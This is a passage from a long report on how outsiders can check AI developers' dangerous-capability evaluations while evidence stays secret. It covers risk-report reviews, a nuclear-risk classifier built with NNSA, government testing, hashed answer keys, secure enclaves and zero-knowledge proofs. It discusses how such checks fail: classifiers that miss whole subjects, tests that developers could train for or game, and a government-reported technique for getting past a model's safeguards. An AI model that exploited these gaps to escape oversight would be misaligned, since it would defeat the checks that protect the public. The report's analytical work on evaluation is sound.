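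The reliance on a few experts will be harder to fix. MCNAIR recommends that Anthropic recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, and notes that the company had apparently introduced no new ones for CB-2 since 28 May. Automated tests would be faster, which matters if developers have less time before each release. But a program cannot easily judge whether a new idea for a weapon would work, so the shortage of experts may still limit testing.

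The reviews of Opus 4.6, gpt-oss and Mythos 5.1 show what reviewers gain and lose at each level of access.

| | METR on Opus 4.6 | Assessors on gpt-oss | MCNAIR on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Unpublished survey questions, monitoring results and answers from staff | Training methods, results and records of the model's attempts | Published documents |
| What reviewers could discover | A miscounted answer and a badly designed question | Weaknesses in the method, in time to correct them | A small panel and the lack of outside assessment |
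| What they had to take on trust | Anthropic's summaries of its follow-up conversations | OpenAI's execution of the training | The accuracy and completeness of the published evidence |
| Who could block publication | Anthropic | OpenAI, under its usual terms | Nobody |

MCNAIR's independence is an advantage, since it needed no contract and could publish whatever it liked. But its agreement with Anthropic adds less than METR's would have, because it confirms only that the published evidence points towards the conclusion.

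### Who can demand a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains detailed rules for external review but makes it compulsory only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-2 alone would therefore not make a review compulsory, however much of the biological evidence Anthropic redacted. This is a serious gap, because biological evidence is among the material the public is least likely to see.

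Redactions are significant if they prevent someone who reads only the public version from judging whether the conclusion is right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose the board) can each decide alone that redactions are significant.

The Trust can also ask for a review of any risk report, or of particular sections, and the review may be private. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the Trust gained this power, along with the right to approve the reviewers, in a version of the policy that took effect on 29 April 2026.

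The Trust had not used the power when Anthropic published its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thought it should use it next time at the latest. There was already a good case for using it in August, because Anthropic had just corrected its February rating and said that the discovery made other similar problems more likely.

In a full review of Anthropic's risk report, the reviewers must be experts on how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect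 its legal rights.

Apart from confidential information, the reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. On paper these terms are better than those of METR's pilot, since they include no general veto. But the review does not have to be finished before the board considers the report, although Anthropic says it will work towards this.

### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

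Evaluators can also refuse work whose terms are bad. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped develop as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published its own practices alongside it.

SecureBio asks some companies to pay the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses which arrangement applies and never takes a payment that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. A developer can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but cannot remove results to hide poor performance or other unwelcome findings. SecureBio also promises to say when it did not get enough access to judge a model properly.

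These rules are hard to reconcile with the terms OpenAI published in 2025, under which it reviews and approves outside publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models, may have agreed to different terms with the company, but it is unclear from the general policies whose rule would apply if the two disagreed about a finding. A public report should therefore state the terms that applied to the assessment it describes.

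Evaluators may also learn more by working inside a company. In September 2026, AI developers pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work this way. In June, METR (2026) had described an earlier case in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. The researcher tested the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents instead of relying on the company's description of it.

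An embedded evaluator might have been able to read the survey follow-ups in full, or to notice that the filters were off for contractors. But working inside the company does little for evaluators' independence if the company decides what they examine and what they publish.

### What a report has to contain

Reviewers who work from the public record depend on what the developer chooses to publish. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would make those choices less arbitrary. A report that meets the standard can still reach the wrong conclusion, but reviewers should be able to find the mistake more easily.

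The three model reports that Reed and colleagues compared show why outside review is needed. Google DeepMind had left out the experts' virology score, but Reed and colleagues could add it because it was public. An outsider could not have looked up such a score for Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons.

The third-party statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend would serve as an attestation when a detail is too sensitive to publish. In an attestation, a reviewer publicly states whether non-public evidence supports a claim.

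### What an attestation adds

A reviewer's endorsement is stronger evidence if the reviewer would have refused to endorse a weak claim. Suppose a developer's evidence supports 70 of its 100 claims. A careful reviewer endorses 63 of those 70 and 9 of the other 30, so an endorsement raises the chance that a claim is sound from 70% to 87.5% (63 of 72). A reviewer who is afraid of losing the developer as a client might endorse the same 63 sound claims but 21 of the weak ones. An endorsement would then raise the chance only to 75% (63 of 84). The rules on funding and vetoes exist largely to prevent such leniency.

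The public also needs to know how far it can check the reasoning without the hidden evidence. Suppose one paragraph of the laboratory's report on lysozyme is blacked out. If the paragraph names the company that sold the column, the omission hardly matters, but if it describes an eleventh student who succeeded with the model's help, it undermines the whole report. A reviewer who has read the paragraph can say whether it affects the conclusion without revealing its contents.

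METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies' redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. Readers who trust METR on this point can assess most of its argument for themselves. SecureBio promises to indicate whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions.

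Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to say whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. The last requirement doesn't oblige reviewers to say when they agree with Anthropic only because of a redacted passage, so the public could mistake an argument that depends on secret evidence for one that the published text supports. Extending the requirement to cover agreements would be easy.

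To judge redactions, a reviewer must be able to read the redacted text. In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text of a risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) also received the unredacted version of a later report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions on four criteria.

However, a developer can also keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of the report rather than redacting it. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the section on automated research, although that section relied heavily on unpublished survey answers, monitoring results and test suites. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. An attestation about redactions alone would not have covered the most important unpublished evidence.

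Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August risk report. The company had given Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review the draft. According to Constantin, the model wrote that the incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published this criticism, so the public at least knows that something potentially important is missing.

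A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, and its comments do not settle whether the incident should have changed the risk rating. An outside reviewer with the unredacted report could have answered that question in a sentence. The reviewer should also list any evidence it requested but did not receive, since it cannot vouch for what it has not seen.

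## Government tests whose details stay classified

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic held the secrets and decided what METR could read. When the risk involves nuclear weapons, the AI company itself has to review its model with restricted information, because government scientists may not tell it how the weapons work.

Suppose a government had classified the unusual method of purifying lysozyme, in which the enzyme runs straight through the column. A company's biochemists know only the standard method, so when their model proposes the unusual one, they mark the plan as a failure. A government biochemist would see that the plan works and that the model has worked out the classified method, but could not explain why the plan works without revealing that method. Even marking the plan "correct" would confirm the method to anyone who had read the plan. Officials would therefore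 have to decide how much to tell the company.

| What officials tell the company | What the company can do | What this gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the model failed | Hold the model back or block the whole subject | Very little |
| Warning signs, such as questions about separating egg-white proteins | Build a filter for those conversations | Which subjects worry the officials |
| Whether the filter is right about a set of made-up conversations | Measure the filter's mistakes and correct them | Roughly where the officials draw the line, and more with each round |
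| Why the plan works | Fix the exact problem or dispute the verdict | The secret |

### The nuclear partnership

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, matches the two middle rows. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. The pilot later also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic had disclosed none of the findings when the project became public that November.

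After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says officials wrote the list at a classification level its staff could read. The staff used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

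Checking the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

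In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It flagged none of the harmless prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since errors on 5.2% of the harmful prompts amounted to errors on 3.8% of all prompts (0.038 / 0.052 = 0.73). The share of real conversations that are harmful is surely far lower, so overall accuracy is a poor guide, just as percent agreement is when few answers pass.

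The absence of false alarms in the test is also limited evidence that they would be rare in use. Anthropic does not give the exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 81. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, if one in 1,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

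The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of its real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers. This was a fair test because they did not know the classifier was running, but their prompts were deliberately worrying and so perhaps easier to catch than a careful attacker's.

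### What Anthropic could not check

Anthropic had no way to tell whether the list of indicators was complete. Officials may have left out an indicator because naming it would reveal a secret. In the lysozyme example, they might list questions about egg-white proteins but leave out questions about one particular salt. Because Anthropic based its test prompts on NNSA's examples, the test would probably have the same gap, so the classifier could score 100% and still miss every question about the salt.

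This affects how to interpret the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed. If its misses were random and it checked every conversation, a person who had three worrying conversations would escape notice only about once in 7,000 times. But if it missed a whole subject, someone who asked only about that subject could escape notice every time.

NNSA checked the labels on artificial prompts, but Anthropic decided which of the flagged real conversations were harmless. Its staff can easily recognise a discussion of the news, but they are less likely to recognise a technical question whose importance is clear only to someone who knows the classified information.

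The accuracy figures also measure how well the classifier works, not what Claude can do. The year of red-teaming examined whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but the public cannot infer the answer from the decision to build a classifier. The two sides may have built it because they found something alarming, or as a precaution.

### What the British and American institutes share

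Much of the relevant knowledge about chemistry and biology is in scientific journals, and developers can hire people who have it. Government testers can therefore tell a developer more about these subjects than about nuclear weapons, but they still have some information that the developer lacks.

The UK AI Security Institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025. It tests models for chemical and biological misuse and aims to report its findings to the developer before the model is released. Within the institute, only people on a named list can see a given set of material, and code names hide the company and model being tested. At the time, the institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might concern national security. It also wanted to share enough for developers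 to trust its results and improve their safeguards, without revealing its full testing method.

The institute has since worked more closely with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into continuing tests at various stages of a model's development. The public learns much less about chemical and biological results than about results from the institute's simulated computer networks, where a count of successful attacks reveals little sensitive detail.

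In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could take part. CAISI was also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test models while keeping data confidential. According to *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (Digital Watch), the agreements should support information-sharing and voluntary product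 improvements, so developers will presumably receive more than an overall result.

In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was still not publishing its research in November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think the closer connection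 could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some chemical results still reach the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on roughly 30 models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the test data private, which is a reasonable compromise, though outsiders cannot check the answer key as they did for Humanity's Last Exam.

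### How much of the secrecy is necessary

Some of the officials' reasons for keeping details classified are persuasive. The AI Security Institute notes that explaining in detail how an AI system could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes and attackers. Publishing a test would also let developers train for it. Under US law, nuclear weapon design information can be secret no matter who produces it, so a model's correct answer may itself be classified.

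None of these reasons justifies hiding everything about a test. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends as much openness as is safe in its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guide advises withholding datasets with dangerous content, methods of attacking a model that would help malicious users, and questions that developers could train on. Instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, evaluators should describe how experts created and checked it, perhaps with some artificial examples.

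The guide also recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, the exact model version, the method, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It says they should nearly always include a margin of error. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. Unless the score itself was sensitive, an agency could publish an interval like this for a classified test without revealing any of the questions.

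ISED's guide distinguishes three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need detailed findings to fix a vulnerability. This works well for an ordinary method of getting round a model's safeguards, but badly for the nuclear case, where a developer may need a detail that only the government is allowed to have. The guide has no procedure for a developer who disputes a finding it cannot read.

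The US government is much more secretive about its newest tests. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a classified assessment of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the standards were confidential, and that neither side had to publish results or even disclose that a company had taken part. The White House did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment.

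### Contesting a finding

A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is to answer undisclosed evidence, although it concerned a model's safeguards rather than a classified capability test. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

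Anthropic then examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

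Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its products. But Anthropic could make its argument and build a specific fix only because it knew the technique. If the report had been classified and Anthropic had known only the subject, it would have had to block the whole subject or wait. Blocking all nuclear questions could mean refusing to help students with ordinary engineering coursework.

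A second opinion from assessors with security clearance would reduce the need to trust one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for computer-attack capability and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding.

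This would be a clear improvement, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres, so they may hesitate to contradict it. The centres should record their scores before they learn the agency's verdict, and the government should publish how often the centres and the agency disagree. For nuclear tests, the two US weapons-design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, could each score a sample of the other's results.

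A second opinion does not let the developer argue its case, however. British courts handle a similar problem in some national-security cases by using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence and argue for the person it affects. After reading it, they generally cannot discuss it with that person, who may receive only an outline. A cleared specialist could represent a developer in the same way. The developer's outline could include the broad subject, whether the problem lay in the model or its safeguards, and how many attempts the testers needed. It could also include a comparison with other public models, which was the main point of dispute over Fable 5.

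Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The public has even fewer ways to challenge a verdict. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

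## Cryptographic and hardware methods that keep content hidden

Most of the reviews described so far rely on a person to read the secret material and keep it confidential. Cryptography and special hardware can do part of that job. Some methods hide only the answer key, others hide the questions and the model, and the most ambitious hide everything except whether one claim is true.

### An answer key made of hashes

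*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions of a dangerous-capability evaluation but giving the answers only as hashes, the digital fingerprints that Anthropic uses in its ledger of software flaws. Anyone could then test a model and check its answers without being able to look up the correct ones.

1. Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes the answers, adding the question to the text so that the same answer has a different hash each time, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
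2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they feel confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The auditor can therefore measure agreement between experts without reading their answers. But every answer must have one exact form, because changing one letter produces a different hash. If the key to a question about egg white is "lysozyme", a model that answers "muramidase", another name for the same enzyme, gets no credit. Two experts who used different names would also appear to disagree, and the auditor would drop a good question. Hashmarks suit short facts, such as the standard name of a chemical, but cannot grade a plan.

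The answers must also be hard to guess. An attacker can find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which hash matches, and can find longer answers by working through a list of candidates. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which with suitable settings takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, an honest tester with 300 questions would need five hours, while an attacker with 10,000 candidates for one question would need about a week. But an attacker who rented 1,000 cores would finish in ten minutes, so slow hashing gives little protection if the list of plausible answers is short.

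Language models can shorten the list of answers to try. A model that rarely gets a question right on the first attempt may still include the right answer among its first 100, which one processor core could check in under two hours. Bricman replies that such a model already had some of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make guessing harder than other ways of finding out. The first reply is not very reassuring, because someone with 100 possible answers may not know which is right until they find the one that matches the hash. Publishing a way to check only the total score would not solve this, since an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed.

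The questions themselves can draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions were sensitive, a model could score 90% and miss every sensitive one. A developer could also run the test in private and lie about the result. Hashmarks are therefore useful mainly to developers who want to know what their own models can do.

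### Tests inside sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It can also produce a fingerprint of the software it is running and sign it with a key that comes from secrets built into the chip. An evaluator and a developer first agree on the software for a test. After both have checked the signed fingerprint, the evaluator sends its questions and the developer sends its model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed result and shuts down.

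In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a trial evaluation in a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used a public model and public data in place of secret ones. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, an open set of biology questions and answers. OpenMined provided the software that let the two sides propose, approve and run the test.

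With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the test. The test used five questions and a tiny model, so neither figure is much of a guide to how long a real evaluation would take. The more useful finding is that agreeing on the test took far longer than running it.

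In the trial, the evaluators could see GPT-2's architecture (the arrangement of its internal parts) but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Beers and Toner add that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. These disclosures didn't matter because the trial used public stand-ins, but a developer might refuse to reveal a new model's architecture, and an evaluator might not want the developer to know its methods.

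### Why evaluators need privacy too

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that most proposals for outside testing protect only the developer. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. For example, an evaluator may need to know how a developer trained its model. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within agreed limits, but watching could reveal the test.

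Evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can in principle record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that promise.

Knowing the method can be enough to distort a test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need software to recognise one.

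The best argument for telling developers how their model will be tested is that they can help evaluators get more out of it. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and accept that evaluators may have to rediscover some things. Sharing the general method with developers but not the questions would often be a reasonable compromise.

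### The first enclave test with real secrets

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Trask, Messing and colleagues give the details in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested it with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

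The protection still depended heavily on trust. An enclave is safe only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against the user and the software inside has no leaks. Here the cloud company was Google, from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increased the trust placed in Google.

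Normally, either side can redact parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

Computation slows by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, although the largest models would also need many linked enclaves. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, so the public learns nothing new about the model.

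AVERI's staff also had to decrypt the responses and judge them, so the enclave hid the test from the developer but the review still needed graders who could see the full details. A grading program could run inside the enclave instead, but automated graders make errors.

### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. It relies on mathematics alone, whereas an enclave requires people to trust a chip.

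Suppose a biochemist claims she can tell apart two tubes of clear liquid that look identical to her colleague. He takes the tubes out of her sight, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them back and asks her whether he did. They repeat this 20 times. The exchange has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof.

- Completeness means that an honest person can prove a true claim. If the biochemist can tell the tubes apart, she answers correctly every time.
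- Soundness means that a cheat will almost certainly fail to prove a false one. If she is guessing, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.
- Zero knowledge means that the other person learns nothing except that the claim is true. Her colleague hears only whether he swapped the tubes, which he already knew.

Cryptographers can build such a proof, under standard assumptions, for any claim that an ordinary program could quickly check if it had the secret. In a test of an AI model, the secret might be the model's weights, and the claim might be that they produced a certain score on a certain set of questions. Bricman mentions such proofs as a possible future remedy for developers misreporting their scores on a hashmark.

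### Proving that software has a flaw

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the software flaws behind Anthropic's hashes are real, which the hashes alone cannot do. Suppose a researcher has found an exploit, an input that makes a program do something it should not. The researcher and a reviewer agree on the exact version of the program and on a rule, for example that the program must never write outside its own memory. The researcher's computer then runs the program on the hidden input and produces a proof that every step followed the processor's instructions and that one of the steps broke the rule. The reviewer can check the proof without seeing the input.

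The proof has to cover every step the processor takes, so producing it requires far more computing than running the exploit. This can make the method impractical for large, long-running programs. The result also depends on an accurate description of the processor and on proof software without serious bugs. The program's name and the rule are public, which gives an attacker a place to start looking.

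A recent case from quantum computing shows that software bugs can undermine a zero-knowledge proof. In March 2026, Google published such a proof that it had an efficient design for breaking a common type of encryption on a future quantum computer. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that others could verify the claim without learning the details of the attack. About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's proof software to publish a proof of a design that seemed to beat Google's on every measure, though it had no better design (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google's scientific claims were unaffected, but until it fixed the bugs, its proof was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

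*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others had matched and improved the hidden design within about two months. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers behind the original work, wrote that they had not expected the proofs to survive the year. A convincing proof that something exists also gives other people a reason to look for it, which is a serious drawback if the secret is a new kind of weapon.

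### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Zero-knowledge proofs can also apply to physical objects. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors may want to confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads and not fakes, while the country wants to keep the warheads' design secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to do both in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

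The inspectors shine a beam of neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. An ordinary scan would reveal the design, so the country secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a real warhead brings them all to the same total. For example, if 300 neutrons should reach a detector, the country loads it with 700. Every detector behind a real warhead then shows about 1,000, as if there were nothing in the beam. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through to that detector, it shows about 1,100. Random variation in such a count is only about 32, so an extra 100 would be hard to explain by chance.

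A dishonest country could load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. The inspectors therefore also scan a warhead they believe is real, and choose at random which set of loaded detectors to use on each object. A country that has prepared one set for the fake will be caught whenever the inspectors use that set on the other object. Its chance of escaping detection is one in two in each round, or about one in 1,000 over ten rounds.

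Comparing warheads this way requires a neutron source, special detectors and access to a secure site. The objects must also be lined up precisely, since a misaligned warhead produces uneven counts that could reveal something about its shape. The most important assumption is that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors might take it from a missile on active duty, where a country would be unlikely to put a fake. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested their proposal in computer simulations, and physicists later demonstrated the comparison on small metal cubes.

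The same approach would be difficult to use for a model's answer about a weapon. Reviewers may have no trusted plan to compare the answer with, and a plan that looks completely different could also work.

### When a proof depends on an outside judgement

Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs cover claims that a computer can check by itself, but a verdict on a dangerous capability may depend on an expert's opinion or a laboratory measurement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, call an outside source of such answers an oracle. They prove that no general method can verify every computation that relies on an oracle while keeping the underlying data secret, even if the checker has plenty of time.

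One of their examples is a company that claims its secret drug molecule passes 20 laboratory tests. A possible partner wants proof. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, invent 20 passes and then behave exactly as an honest company would if those results were real. A partner who never has the molecule tested must therefore either believe the dishonest company or reject the honest one. The only way to tell them apart is to order a test of the molecule, which requires knowing what it is.

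The proof makes this precise with a table of random results, with a row for each possible secret and a column for each test. It rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the checker may learn part of the secret but not enough to reconstruct it or find another secret that would pass. Real tests are not random, so some claims may still be provable in private.

Adding a second AI system to argue against the first does not help. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the drug company's partner.

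Chiesa and colleagues also offer a solution in which the laboratory adds a digital signature to each result that nobody else can forge. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed results and that they support its claim, so the partner never has to order a test. This works for every computation of this kind, given a standard assumption about hash functions. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone must trust it to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key.

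In a review of a dangerous capability, cleared experts could take the laboratory's role. Three biochemists might grade a secret plan and sign their scores, and the developer could then prove that the average was below the pass mark without revealing the plan or any individual score. If the developer had to prove only that three qualified experts had signed low scores, it could ask ten experts and use the three lowest scores. The developer should therefore have to name the panel before grading begins and include every score in the proof.

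### Deciding what the proof means

Each of these methods establishes a narrow fact, and someone with the right knowledge has to connect it to the danger.

| Method | What it can establish | What an expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hashmark | The model gave the same answer as the experts | Whether the answer is right, and whether knowing it would help an attacker |
| Secure enclave | The agreed software ran and produced this result | Whether the questions measure the dangerous ability |
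| Proof of a software flaw | A hidden input makes the program break a stated rule | Whether an attacker could use the flaw in practice |
| Warhead comparison | Two objects look the same to a neutron beam | Whether the reference object is a real warhead |
| Proof from signed grades | The named graders signed scores that led to this verdict | Whether the graders were right |

When Claude and Temporal's maintainers disagreed about how serious a flaw was, a zero-knowledge proof could have shown only that the flaw was real, which neither side disputed.

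Reviewers can openly discuss much of what a proven fact would imply about danger, because the wording of a claim is often harmless even when the evidence is secret. For example, a developer might want to prove that its model scored below 20% on a hidden set of questions with a budget of one million tokens. Restricted-view reviewers could object before the test that the budget is too small, or ask how human experts scored on the same questions. Only a cleared expert could confirm that the questions cover the hardest parts of making a weapon.
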